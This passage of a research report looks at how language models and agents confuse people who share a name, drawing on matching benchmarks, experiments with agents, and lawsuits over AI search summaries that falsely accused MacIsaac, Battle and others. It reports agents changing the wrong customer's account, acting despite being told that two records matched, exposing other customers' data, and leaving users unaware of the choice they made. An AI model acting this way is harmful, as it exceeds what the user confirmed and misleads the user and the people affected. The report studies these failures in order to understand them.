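The study can't show how the models handle thin evidence, because every customer and list entry had a date of birth. Huyut also excluded 72 innocent customers whose alerts the policy gave no grounds to clear, the cases in the data most like MatchDesk's undecidable ones. About a tenth of the customers were listed people, far more than at any real bank, so the figures per 1,000 customers are useful for comparing the systems but don't predict a bank's workload. The models ran with reasoning switched off, and larger or reasoning models might do better.

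### Names in other scripts and spellings

In Huyut's test, the fuzzy search alone missed 83 of the 1,200 listed customers before any model saw an alert, at least three times as many as any of the models wrongly cleared. The search found every listed customer whose exact name was on the list, but only 69% of those with a Turkish spelling of an Arabic name, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Adding a second search that used embeddings, a way of comparing names by similarities that a model has learned from text, raised this to 74%.

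Searches that use language models can do much better than this when the two names are in different languages. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) compared them with two widely used programs that apply Fellegi and Sunter's method on linking names in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish to their English forms. The language model methods found many of the true matches, while the older programs found few because the two versions of a name have little text in common.

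The advantage disappears with ordinary English records. Dasanaike linked North Carolina voters to a file of a million voters by name and birth year, and every method got nearly all of them right. That average mostly reflects people with uncommon names. A million American adults would include roughly a hundred people named James Smith, so one or two would be born in any given year, and only a middle name could separate two born in the same year.

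In a second version of the voter test, Dasanaike removed the true match for one voter in five, so the right answer for those voters was no link. The same is true for an applicant with a clean record whose namesake has a conviction. In this version of the test, the older programs did better than Dasanaike's new method when each used a cut-off that didn't need labelled examples.

Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, gave models two names and asked whether they belonged to the same person. They used 601 people from Wikidata with two names each, such as a birth name and a pseudonym. Both names were available in the Latin alphabet and in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. When asked in Marathi, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered yes for 35.1% of the people with the names in Latin letters and 8.5% with the names in Devanagari. For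 374 of the same people, with the names in Malayalam script and the question in Malayalam, it answered yes for 5.3%.

These rates are low even in Latin letters because a pseudonym often isn't spelled like the birth name, so matching the two requires knowledge of who the person is. The fall from 35.1% to 8.5% is the better evidence of the effect of script, since the people and the question stayed the same.

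Qwen rejected over 98% of the pairs that named different people. Gemma-2-2b, an even smaller model, accepted about 75% of such pairs and 92% of the true pairs when the question was in Marathi and the names were in Devanagari. One model could therefore fail to find a person whose name is usually written in another script, while a different model could easily confuse that person with a stranger.

Much of Qwen's problem was a badly placed cut-off. In the Malayalam test, it scored a true pair higher than a false pair about 93% of the time, yet it rejected almost all the true pairs. In Devanagari, Gopal and colleagues added a fixed amount, chosen on separate examples, to every score. On 120 people held out for testing, Qwen then accepted 81% of true pairs, up from 6%, and 5% of false pairs, up from 1%. A bank that runs its own model could make the same adjustment, but customers of commercial models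 often can't because, as Dasanaike notes, those models rarely provide the probabilities behind their answers.

Gopal and colleagues tested models of up to 24 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Performance may drop less between scripts with larger models, but Smith and colleagues found that larger models also missed matches of this kind.

### How the four tests compare

None of the four tests includes every situation that causes trouble.

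| Study | Different people with the same name | Too little evidence to decide | Names in different scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Hatfield | None | None | None |
| Smith and colleagues | Yes | Not labelled, and the model must still answer | 3.8% of pairs |
| Selvam and Ghosh | Yes | 160 of 540 pairs | None |
| Huyut | Yes, with birth dates at least five years apart | Excluded | Some list entries only |

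The better models are good at telling namesakes apart when the records contain conflicting identifiers. In MatchDesk, all three models rejected all 120 pairs of different people with full evidence, and GPT-4o rejected 96% of the different entities in the OpenSanctions data. But a conflicting identity number or a birth date five years off makes a case easy. It is harder when a stranger has the same common name and there is no other identifier to compare, and the shared-name arithmetic suggests that this happens much more often on the open web. Only MatchDesk tests anything like this. On its 160 synthetic pairs, the rate of unsupported matches ranged from under 1% to 38%.

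The studies also don't break down errors by how common the name is. This would be easy to add for Huyut's and MatchDesk's customers, since the researchers generated the names.

Three of the studies compare language models with other software, and MatchDesk compares models only with each other. None measures how well people do on the same cases. In SEARCH's 1999 study, the Florida clerks wrongly ruled out 230 of about 4,560 true matches, or 5%, while Huyut's models wrongly cleared about 2% of listed people. The clerks worked with real records that had real mistakes in them, so these figures don't show that the models are better. The clerks' error rate does suggest that the analysts who now do this work would not meet a standard that allows no misses.

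## Experiments on agents that search, read and act

Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to look into an applicant named Maria Garcia, a bookkeeper in Fresno. The agent has to write a search query, pick from the results, read the pages, combine what it finds into a profile and write a report, rather than compare two records it has been given. It may then email someone or change a record. More than 25,000 Americans are named Maria Garcia, and the agent can confuse the applicant with one of the others at any of these steps.

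Researchers have measured namesake errors much better at some steps than at others. The clearest error rate for people is for the acting step. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, put two customers with the same name in a database, and agents that saw the wrong one first changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations. The evidence on reading comes from old models and mixes people with places and albums, and the evidence on merging is about companies. Three studies measured how accurately agents search for people, but their main results don't give a separate rate for namesake errors.

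### Searching

If the agent searches for the name alone, ten results can cover at most ten of the 25,000 people who share it. Search engines tend to favour pages that many other sites link to, so a mayor or a defendant in a well-known trial will usually rank above a bookkeeper. Adding "Fresno" or "bookkeeper" to the query helps if a page about the applicant contains those words. Many people have no such page, so every result is about somebody else and any page the agent accepts is a false match.

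A search can also hide that there is more than one candidate. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) built the questions in *AmbigDocs* around names that several Wikipedia articles share, such as "Judge Day". On average, each question had answers for about three bearers of the name. A search tool fetched the five passages it ranked as the best match for the question, but on average only 1.2 of the five were among the passages that held those answers. An agent reading the five would often find one answer and no sign of the others.

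Chernakov and colleagues tested their adverse media agent with three language models on four groups of people and compared the average risk scores, which run from 0 to 1.

| Group | Average score, lowest of three models | Average score, highest of three models |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific computer scientists | 0.015 | 0.029 |
| Politicians and other public officials | 0.063 | 0.087 |
| People on regulators' watchlists | 0.167 | 0.179 |
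| People on OFAC's sanctions list | 0.730 | 0.863 |

The scores rise in the right order, but no group consisted of innocent people who share a name with someone on a list. The computer scientists were an easy sample, because a search for someone who publishes constantly at leading conferences mostly finds that person's own papers. If the agent had only a name, it would fetch the same ten pages for a sanctioned arms dealer and a shopkeeper with the same name, and would have to give both about the same score. Chernakov and colleagues did not count how many pages were about the wrong person.

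Chen and colleagues checked whether facts belonged to the right person. They gave their profiling agent the name and affiliation of each of 30 first authors from a computer science conference, all of whom had consented. Reviewers accepted a fact only if it was true and clearly about that author. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the other two.

| Who did the research | Facts per person | Accurate | Wrong facts per person |
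|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 7 |
| Profiling agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 21 |
| GPT-4o with web search and reasoning | 9 | 92% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search and reasoning | 17 | 4% | 16 |
| Three PhD students (average) | 15 | 100% | 0 |

The accuracy rates don't show whether a wrong fact came from a namesake, was out of date or was made up. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4% in the fourth row could mean that it wrote about other people or that it made up nearly everything. Gemini did far better inside the profiling agent, which checks each page against the information it already has about the person before using the page.

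The 30 authors were also among the easiest people to tell apart from others with the same name, because scholars have a lot of reliable public data and the agent began with each one's university or employer. Chen and colleagues chose scholars because that data makes them a worst case for privacy.

In a second study, 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations checked their own profiles, with GPT-4.1 as the only model. They confirmed 92% of the facts but only 70% of the links. The academics had confirmed 79% of the facts and over 99% of the links. In the first study, a link counted as correct if it opened and matched the person. If the volunteers used the same test, about 2.6 of the roughly 9 links in each profile were dead or led to somebody else. Namesakes can account for at most that 30% of links, and perhaps much less, since the two studies also had different judges.

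*PeopleSearchBench* (2026) tests a different type of search, in which the user describes the kind of people they want, such as senior machine learning engineers at Google in the Bay Area, and the tool returns a list. It covers 119 queries and four tools. A language model splits each query into criteria, then a checker searches the web to see whether each person on the list meets them. Lessie, one of the four tools, scored highest with 65 points out of 100, and members of its team are among the benchmark's authors.

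The benchmark sorts errors into four types: people who don't meet the criteria, suitable people the tool missed, incomplete profiles, and queries that returned nobody suitable. None covers a profile that combines two people, and such a profile could score well. If one Maria Garcia has the right job and another lives in the right city, a profile that merges them would meet both criteria. It would also have more fields filled in, which raises the score. The checker might miss the error, because it would be searching the web for the same name.

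### Reading

Suppose the search does return pages about several people with the name. The agent then has to keep them apart as it reads. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving five models the right passages directly, so that the search tool couldn't affect the result. They sorted the answers into five types:

- A complete answer gives every correct answer and says whom or what each one belongs to.
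- A partial answer leaves some out but labels the ones it gives.
- An ambiguous answer gives one correct answer without saying which bearer of the name it is about.
- A merged answer gives several answers without saying which belongs to whom.
- The model can also give no answer.

One question was when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. GPT-4 named both men and gave their dates. Llama 2 7B treated them as one person, writing that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again from October 19, 1829".

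The table gives the share of each type. The last column shows GPT-4 after Lee and colleagues added two worked examples to its prompt.

| Type of answer | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7% | 33% | 39% | 59% |
| Partial | 47% | 42% | 25% | 24% |
| Ambiguous | 19% | 4% | 12% | 3% |
| Merged | 20% | 19% | 21% | 13% |
| None | 7% | 2% | 3% | 1% |

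Lee and colleagues call merged answers the most problematic. For a background check, an ambiguous answer is probably as bad. It looks like a plain statement about the applicant and may be about someone else. Taking the two together, a third of GPT-4's answers did not make clear whose facts they contained, and the examples cut this to about a sixth. (The 21% may be slightly too high for true merging, because the program that sorted the answers put anything that fitted no other type under "merged", including answers that labelled one person but not another.)

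The models could read a single passage well enough, recovering 77% to 86% of the words in the correct answer. When given all the passages at once, they recovered 39% to 63%.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because every model in the test is several generations old. The questions cover lakes, temples and albums as well as people. The test was easier than searching the open web in one respect, because each passage came with its Wikipedia title, such as "Felix Grundy", which a local news story about an arrest doesn't have. It also differed from a background check. The question didn't specify which senator it meant, so the right response was to report both, whereas a recruiter wants only one Maria Garcia and a good agent would have to leave the others out.

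The MatchDesk pilot found that current models are much better at telling people with the same name apart when their records conflict. The models in the pilot were weakest when there was little evidence, a condition Lee and colleagues did not test.

### Merging

After reading each page, the agent has to decide what to add to its profile. Chen and colleagues' agent probably works like many others. It compares each new page with the name and affiliation it started from and with everything it has added since, and it turns the new facts into keywords for the next search. This should make the agent more accurate if the profile is right, since it has more to compare, but if the profile already includes a namesake's page, the next page about that namesake will look like a better match.

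Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, measured how the size of a profile affects what a model will add to it. They chose 266 French companies that had won public contracts and had at least 17 records each. Every record had a company name, a town and a postcode. The researchers used official registration numbers, which they hid from the models, to determine which company each record belonged to.

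For each company, a model saw a profile of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 records and was told that all of them had been verified as belonging to one company. It then had to say whether a new record belonged to the same company. In some cases the record did, and in 532 others it belonged to a different company with a similar name. The new record stayed the same while the profile grew, so any change in the answer came from the profile.

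| Model | Wrong records accepted, 1 record in profile | Wrong records accepted, 16 records | True records accepted, 1 record | True records accepted, 16 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5% | 36.8% | 18% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.4% | 33.8% | 43% | 81% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.4% | 24.1% | 3% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.5% | 24.5% | 11% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 22.0% | 0% | 53% |

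(The two Claude models saw a random 100 of the 266 companies.)

All eight models in the study accepted far more records, both true and false, when given a larger profile, mostly because they became less strict rather than better at telling true records from false ones. For Qwen2.5-32B, the chance of scoring a true record above a false one rose only from 72% to 80%. Han and colleagues also set the cut-off so that a 16-record profile let in no more false records than a 1-record profile. Five of the six open models then found fewer true records with the larger profile, or only slightly more.

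Repeating one record 16 times lowered the rate of false matches for five of the six open models, so longer text alone did not cause the effect. The cause seems to be variety, because each different record adds a town or spelling that a stranger's record can resemble. Each town, employer or nickname in Maria Garcia's profile would likewise give the next Maria Garcia something to match.

Of the wrong companies, 97 had exactly the same name as one of the 16 records in the profile, which makes them the closest thing in the study to human namesakes. The six open models accepted between 60% and 98% of them, compared with 8% to 24% of the wrong companies whose names differed (calculated from the published rates). Accepting them was always wrong, but it was a reasonable guess because the instructions counted branches of a company in different towns as one company.

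Han and colleagues also replaced one of the four true records in a profile with a record from an intruder company, then offered the model a second record from that company. Qwen2.5-32B accepted the second record 55% of the time, up from 31% with a clean profile. The rate rose from 13% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning switched on, and from 7.5% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. One wrong record in the profile therefore roughly doubled the chance that these models would accept another.

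The study tested organisations, so its error rates shouldn't be applied to people. A company can have dozens of addresses at once, so varied addresses in its profile are normal. A person has only one date of birth, and a page with a different one ought to stop the agent from accepting it, but news stories and web pages seldom give a date of birth. The effect of profile size also depended on how well each record identified the company. On Czech and Bulgarian contract notices, where one full address was usually enough to identify the company, larger profiles did not make the models accept more wrong records. A planted wrong record still led to many more errors there, with Qwen2.5-32B's acceptance of the same wrong company's other records rising from 2.4% to 67.5%.

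I expect the effect to go in the same direction for private individuals, because a web page about one of them is usually weak evidence of identity, much like a French company's name and town.

### Writing up

By the time the agent writes its report, it usually no longer checks whether the pages are about one person. Chernakov and colleagues' agent ends by asking a language model how risky it would be to do business with "this person, based on the context", where the context is the scores and explanations from all the pages. This wording assumes that the pages describe one person, though the model is also given the earlier step's confidence about each page's identity.

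The agent's averages can also mislead. Suppose eight of the ten pages are about the applicant and score 0 for risk, while the other two describe a namesake's fraud and score 0.9 each. The average is 0.18, about the same as the average final score for people on regulators' watchlists. A reader would think the applicant had some minor trouble in their past, when in fact they had none and the fraud was the namesake's.

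None of the three search studies measured whether the finished text distinguished between two people with the same name. Chen and colleagues came closest, but they checked the facts individually rather than the profile as a whole.

### Asking the user

An agent that isn't sure which person the user means can ask the user. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents do this, with 210 questions in English and Chinese. Each question describes something little known using only the features it shares with something famous. One describes a sport with two teams, fast projectiles and protective gear. Baseball fits, but the answer is Hornussen, in which players hit a puck with a long rod. The agent could search the web or ask yes-or-no questions of a simulated user who knew the missing details.

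GPT-5, the best of 17 models, answered 13.7% of the questions correctly. When Deng and colleagues gave it the missing details, it answered 68% correctly, so it had the ability to answer most of them. But given up to 20 rounds, it asked an average of only about two questions. When Deng and colleagues forced it to ask eight before answering, its accuracy doubled from 20% to 40%.

Asking a lot wasn't enough either. GPT-4o-mini used 74% of its rounds for questions, more than any other model, and got only 7% right.

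The low scores come partly from how Deng and colleagues chose the questions. They revised any question that at least two of three strong models could answer by searching without asking for clarification, so the questions left are ones where guessing fails. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The test is better evidence that models of that period asked too little than of how often they would get an ordinary question wrong.

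*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) introduces a later benchmark, DiscoBench, which puts one to three unclear points into each question. These can be a description that fits several entities, an unspecified version or date, an unstated standard for ranking things, or a factual mistake by the user. Zhao and colleagues cite its finding that agents tend to notice factual mistakes more easily than descriptions that fit several entities. This matters for people who share a name, because a question about "Maria Garcia of Fresno" can fit several people without containing a factual mistake.

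Neither benchmark is specifically about people, and there are reasons to expect people to be harder to identify in some ways and easier in others. They are harder because a full name looks specific. A vague description of a sport suggests that more than one thing could fit, but a recruiter who types a first name, a last name and a town seems to have identified one person. An agent that runs overnight may also have nobody to ask which person was meant.

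Once the agent asks the user a question, identifying the right person is easier than finding the answer in InteractComp, where the simulated user could reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". A recruiter has the applicant's CV and possibly a date of birth, so one good question might be enough. The recruiter can reply with an employer and the years the applicant worked there, and the agent can compare those with the page it found.

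A clarifying question has to have an answer that distinguishes the candidates. "Is your name Maria Garcia?" would not help if both candidates have that name. Zhao and colleagues recorded 14 cases in which two of the newest models noticed that two customers matched, told the user, and then changed the wrong customer's account anyway. In ten of those cases the user's answer could not have distinguished the two accounts, and in none did it single out the wrong one.

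### Acting on a record

In Zhao and colleagues' first experiment, an agent gets a short instruction such as "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva." It has tools to search, open a record, and carry out the action, which can't be undone. Some runs have one reservation under that name, and others have two with different details. When there are two, the agent can't tell from the instruction which one the user means and should ask, so any cancellation counts as acting too soon.

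The researchers varied only what the search tool returned. They ran 36 models, plus three of the newest (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra), on 16 instructions of this kind across 14 domains.

| What exists and what the search returns | 36 earlier models acted | Three newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| One record exists, search returns it | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two exist, search returns the first and no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
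| Two exist, search returns the first with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two exist, search returns the first and says there are two | 54% | 0% |
| Two exist, search returns both | 20% | 0% |

(One of the 36 did not run the version with the note.)

The fourth row has the most surprising result for the earlier models. Although they had been told that two records matched, more than half the time they acted on the one they could see. When asked separately how many reservations there were, they could usually give the right number, and many mentioned the count in their reasoning before cancelling. Models that opened the second record rarely went on to cancel, while about three quarters of the rest did. Longer reasoning helped one model, gpt-oss-120b, a great deal. It opened the second record in under 10% of runs at low effort and over 90% at high effort, where it almost stopped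 acting on the wrong evidence.

When the search results showed that a second record existed, the newest models always opened it and then never acted. This is a large improvement, but the second row shows that it depends entirely on the search tool. When the tool returned one record and no hint of another, the newest models acted almost every time.

Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can look up is the same whether one record exists or two, the agent must be equally likely in both cases to act before it asks its first question. A more careful model can ask more often, but it will then ask just as often when there is only one record. The same reasoning applies to search. If all ten results for a name are about a namesake, and the agent knows nothing else about the applicant, it cannot tell that the applicant is someone else, however carefully it reads.

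Three other results from this experiment matter for people who share a name:

- If the user added "There is only one", the models that reliably acted on a single record became more likely to act despite a count of two. The rate rose from 65% to 78%, even though the count proved the user wrong.
- Showing both records protected less when the task was to send a record's details to a third party than when it was to cancel something. Sending a namesake's file to a stranger is the more serious error of the two.
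- Making the action reversible led cautious models to act more. Most of those that acted when told of a second record did not tell the user about it in most runs, so the user would not have known that there was anything to undo.

How often real tools hide a second record is less certain. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to read the code of 418 lookup tools. Among the tools from outside the benchmarks that limit their results, about two in five don't indicate that there are more. Nearly all of them return at least ten results, so two customers with the same name would both appear. But a bank with a million customers who resemble the US population would have about 75 named Maria Garcia, and a tool that stops at ten would hide 65 of them. The researchers picked the tools by hand, so the two-in-five figure isn't an estimate for all tools.

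### Two customers with one name

The second experiment comes closest to measuring how often an agent mistakes one person for another. It uses tau-bench, an existing test in which an agent handles customer service conversations for an online shop and can cancel orders, change addresses and issue refunds. One of the agent's tools finds a customer by name and zip code and returns the first match. This never caused trouble in the original test because no two customers shared both.

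Zhao and colleagues added a second customer to 87 of the tasks, with the same name and zip code but a different street, email address and orders. Thirteen earlier models handled all the conversations, with another language model playing the customer. The researchers counted a wrong-account change whenever the agent altered the second customer's records or used that customer's payment method.

| What the lookup returned | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
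|---|---|---|---|
| Only one such customer exists | Not possible | Not possible | 65% |
| First match, which was the wrong customer | 23% | 93% | 10% |
| First match, which was the right customer | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| First match, average of both orders | 12% | 46% | 38% |
| Both customers, average of both orders | 5% | 39% | 50% |

When the wrong customer came first, the agent nearly always took that account for the caller's and read out details from it, such as an email address or an order number. In about 19% of conversations, it then changed the account without ever questioning whether it was the caller's. The agent usually did not complete the caller's request.

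Returning both customers cut wrong changes by more than half, and nearly all the remaining ones came after the agent had raised a doubt. But it did little to protect privacy, because agents often opened both profiles to work out which account was the caller's and then revealed something from the wrong one.

Two of the newest models, tested on 40 of the tasks, changed the wrong account in about one in five conversations. In the first experiment, they had done perfectly whenever the search showed that there was a second record, but the lookup in this experiment did not show that.

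The 23% rate applies only when two customers share a name and zip code and the lookup returns the wrong one. The share of all customers who would suffer the error would be far lower. Even for that situation, 23% could be too low. The second customer's account held none of the orders that the caller asked about, so an agent that looked for the order would usually fail to find it, and that probably prevented many wrong changes. Two real namesakes who had both ordered the same shoes would be harder to tell apart. All the customers were synthetic, and each model handled each task once.

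### Choosing whom to email

An agent may also have to choose between people with the same name when it sends a message. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes rules for itself after each task. In one task it had to email the people attending a meeting, and it failed because it typed their names where the email tool needed addresses. Under its new rule, it looks up each name in the contact list first. If several contacts match, it picks the best one by exact name, same city or most recent contact, records the choice, and asks the user only if it still can't decide.

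Matching on exact name can't separate two contacts who are both called Maria Garcia, so an agent would choose by city or recency. One that chose by recency would write to whichever Maria Garcia the user had dealt with last, and the user might never learn that it had chosen between two people.

In the rule's remaining steps, the agent checks that each address has the right format and corrects any that the email tool rejects. A namesake's address would pass both checks because it is a real, working address. The agent learned from an error message, but an email to the wrong Maria Garcia doesn't produce one. The paper gives the rule as an example and does not report how often an agent following it picks the wrong person.

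## Reported cases of AI answers about the wrong person

The customers in those experiments were made up, but lawsuits over AI search answers involve real people. In each of the four cases below, a search engine's AI summary accused a person or company of something that probably came from a story about someone else. Only one case clearly involves two people with nearly the same full name.

| Case | Likely source of the accusation | Names in common | Outcome by late 2026 |
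|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley MacIsaac and Google | Articles about a man with convictions in Atlantic Canada | Surname | MacIsaac dropped the suit |
| Jeffery Battle and Microsoft | Wikipedia page about Jeffrey Leon Battle | Surname, and first name with a different spelling | Judge sent the case to arbitration |
| James Keene and Google | Another man in Keene's own story | Apparently none | Part of the suit is going ahead |
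| Two Munich publishers and Google | Other companies suspected of fraud | Apparently none | Court ordered Google to stop |

### Ashley MacIsaac and a cancelled concert

Ashley MacIsaac, a well-known fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, was due to perform on December 19, 2025 at the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax. The First Nation cancelled the concert after members complained about what they had read in a Google AI Overview, the summary that Google's software writes above its search results. According to National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026), the summary falsely stated that a court had sentenced him for luring someone online and for sexual assault, and that he was on a registry of sex offenders for two decades.

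MacIsaac said he later learned that the claims came from articles about a man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name, iNFOnews.ca reported. The National Post's searches support this. When the paper looked up the sexual offences of a Newfoundland man with that surname, Google returned a warning that the offences had been wrongly linked to the musician.

The reports mention only a shared surname, so even matching on just full names would probably have kept the two men apart. Nobody outside Google can be sure how its software confused them, but one plausible explanation is that news stories give a person's full name once and then use the surname alone. A passage from the middle of a court report might mention only "MacIsaac", and a model searching for facts about the fiddler could wrongly link it to him.

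MacIsaac found out only because the First Nation confronted him with the summary. By the time newspapers covered the cancellation, the false statements were gone. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*, Google spokesperson Wendy Manton called AI Overviews "dynamic and frequently changing" and said Google uses such mistakes to improve its systems. MacIsaac told reporters that Google had apologised, according to a Lethbridge Herald (2025) report published four days after the concert date, but his legal claim says the company never contacted him to apologise or retract the statements. The First Nation apologised publicly.

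Ashley MacIsaac sued in the Ontario Superior Court in February 2026 for at least 1.5 million Canadian dollars, arguing that Google was liable both for the statements and for a badly designed product. Powless (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports that he filed a notice ending the suit on July 29. The court therefore did not rule on whether Google was responsible.

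In May 2026, after Google had removed the errors, AI Overviews for searches of MacIsaac's name still mentioned them, so anyone looking him up would still see his name next to sex crimes, along with a denial.

### Two men named Battle

Jeffery Battle is an Air Force veteran and businessman who calls himself the Aerospace Professor. Jeffrey Leon Battle belonged to the "Portland Seven", a group of Americans who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2023, a search for the businessman on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, could return a paragraph about his career that continued "However, Battle was sentenced" and then described the other man's crimes.

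*New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that the facts about each man were accurate, but Bing's summary was false because it combined them. The author knew of no other website that had done so. According to the complaint, as quoted by the law firm BCLP, the summary linked to Jeffrey Leon Battle's Wikipedia page and was labeled as written by AI. A careful reader who followed the link would have found a page that confirmed the prison sentence, and would have had to notice the spelling of the first name to see the mistake.

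Battle sued in July 2023 without a lawyer. He asked for money and for the removal of the false information from Bing "in perpetuity", according to Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft*. He also alleged that he had told Microsoft about the error.

In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland did not consider whether Microsoft had defamed Battle, because it found that he had agreed to arbitration. Battle had opened a Microsoft account in December 2003, and the terms of service send any dispute about Microsoft's services, including Bing, to a private arbitrator. Microsoft had also required users to accept updated terms to keep using their accounts, and according to its records, Battle clicked "Next" on October 12, 2023, three months after he sued. He objected that the company was putting new arbitration agreements in place during the lawsuit.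 Judge Lydia Kay Griggsby found no evidence of misconduct and held that he had also accepted the August 2022 terms, which contained essentially the same clause. In October 2024 she put the case on hold until the arbitration finished. BCLP comments that the public may never learn the result.

Battle said he was harmed by what strangers saw when they searched for his name. If he had never had a Microsoft account, they would have seen the same thing, but he could have argued his case in open court.

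### James Keene and somebody else's life sentence

Keene's lawsuit looks like a namesake case at first. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), an article on a small site that follows AI lawsuits, lists the statements he objects to. He alleges that AI Overviews described him in May 2025 as serving life without parole, at one point for murdering three women, and in June 2026 as being in Butner, North Carolina.

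The television series *Black Bird* dramatises James Keene's life. He was in prison on a drug conviction when the FBI recruited him to befriend a suspected serial killer and get a confession. The suspect is serving life without parole and has been held at the federal prison in Butner. The software therefore most likely found pages about the right James Keene but, because both men appear in the same story, gave him the other man's sentence.

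Confusion with a namesake isn't completely ruled out. When someone asked about Keene's net worth, Google allegedly answered that the name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity", which could be about anyone with that name. Other alleged statements, such as one calling him a former drug "kingpin", seem to exaggerate his real past. Counting the lawsuit as one namesake case would be misleading, since a single lawsuit can contain two or three kinds of error.

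In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let part of Keene's suit against Google go ahead. Google had argued that its Overviews were starting points for research and not statements of fact, because a disclaimer warned that AI may make mistakes. Durkin found that the two sides disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared, which a judge can't settle on a motion to dismiss. He also treated Keene as a limited public figure, someone well known in connection with a particular matter, so Keene must prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

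Keene's amended complaint, filed on October 14, focuses on what Google knew. He says that he complained at least three times, starting in May 2025, and that Google privately apologised for an "unknown error". He alleges that new false statements kept appearing until late September 2026. Keene has not yet proved these claims in court.

### The publishers in Munich

In Germany, the claimants were companies. When users searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the AI Overview began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices, including subscription traps and unanswered letters, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*. The court found that the publishers had faced no such accusations and that the software had confused them with other companies suspected of fraud. Earlier in 2026,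 the publishers had sent Google a formal demand to stop, but Google had not corrected the summary, ASIS International (2026) reports.

On May 28, 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) held Google directly liable because the summaries were its own content and not mere search results. It granted most of the preliminary injunction that the publishers wanted. An English translation of the judgment shows that one of the banned statements tied a publisher to the other companies. This suggests that the software invented a business relationship rather than simply confusing company names. The ruling matters for people with namesakes because the court treated Google as the author of the answer.

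According to the German law firm SKW Schwarz, once German courts see an AI answer as the provider's own statement, the special protections for search engines and hosting services apply only in a limited way, if at all. The Hamburg Regional Court had taken a similar view in September 2025, when it granted an injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok wrongly wrote that taxpayers funded Campact, a German campaign group. That claim was false but about the right organisation, so neither German ruling shows a namesake error.

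### Whose statement is it?

Search engines have long had legal protection for showing other people's words. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects a service from liability for information someone else provided. Canada's Supreme Court held in 2011 that linking to a defamatory page is not the same as publishing it. European law gives similar protection to services that only pass material on, unless they learn of an obvious violation and fail to act.

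Claimants in all three places answer that the company's software wrote the offending sentence. The Volokh Conspiracy compares this with a blogger who quotes one website about Joe Schmoe the professor and another about Joe Schmoe the criminal. Section 230 generally protects each quotation, but it would probably not protect the blogger for combining them so that the two men seemed to be one. Howard Winkler, a Canadian defamation lawyer with no role in the MacIsaac case, told the National Post that an AI Overview reviews web content and publishes its own summary, so he found it hard to see how Google could avoid being the publisher. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) compares AI summaries to newspaper articles, because both rewrite other people's words.

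The argument is stronger for namesake errors than for most others. When an AI summary merges two people, its sources may all be accurate, in which case the error is entirely the software's. If the summary instead repeats a newspaper's false story, the newspaper is at least partly to blame.

Companies also argue that readers know better than to believe the answers. Google told a federal judge in Illinois in January 2026 that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of their disclaimers, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). This argument seems weak when the error is about identity, because a reader can't learn from "AI responses may include mistakes" that the conviction might belong to another man. The people who complained about MacIsaac's concert evidently believed what they read. TransUnion at least labelled its alerts "potential match", and the Supreme Court still thought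 they were harmful enough to sue over. The Munich court rejected the idea that users have a duty to check, because the summary read as a complete answer and had no visible warning, according to Oxford Law Blogs.

AI answers change, and a wrong answer that disappears by itself may have done less harm. But the claimant also loses the evidence unless someone took a screenshot, and the next version of the answer can be wrong in a new way, as Keene alleges happened to him.

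In the United States, a plaintiff who establishes that Google or Microsoft wrote the sentence must still prove fault. A private person such as Battle would probably have to show at least negligence, and a public figure has to show actual malice. Complaining to the company therefore matters, because an error is much harder to call innocent after someone has pointed it out. The publishers in Munich had an easier task, because German law doesn't require proof of fault for an injunction.

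Notice also mattered in a Quebec case about an ordinary search link. In 2026 the province's Court of Appeal ordered Google to pay a businessman $1.5 million for continuing to index a page that falsely claimed he had been convicted of child molestation, even after he proved that he had not. Winkler doubts that the decision will have much influence elsewhere, since it depended on Quebec's Civil Code.

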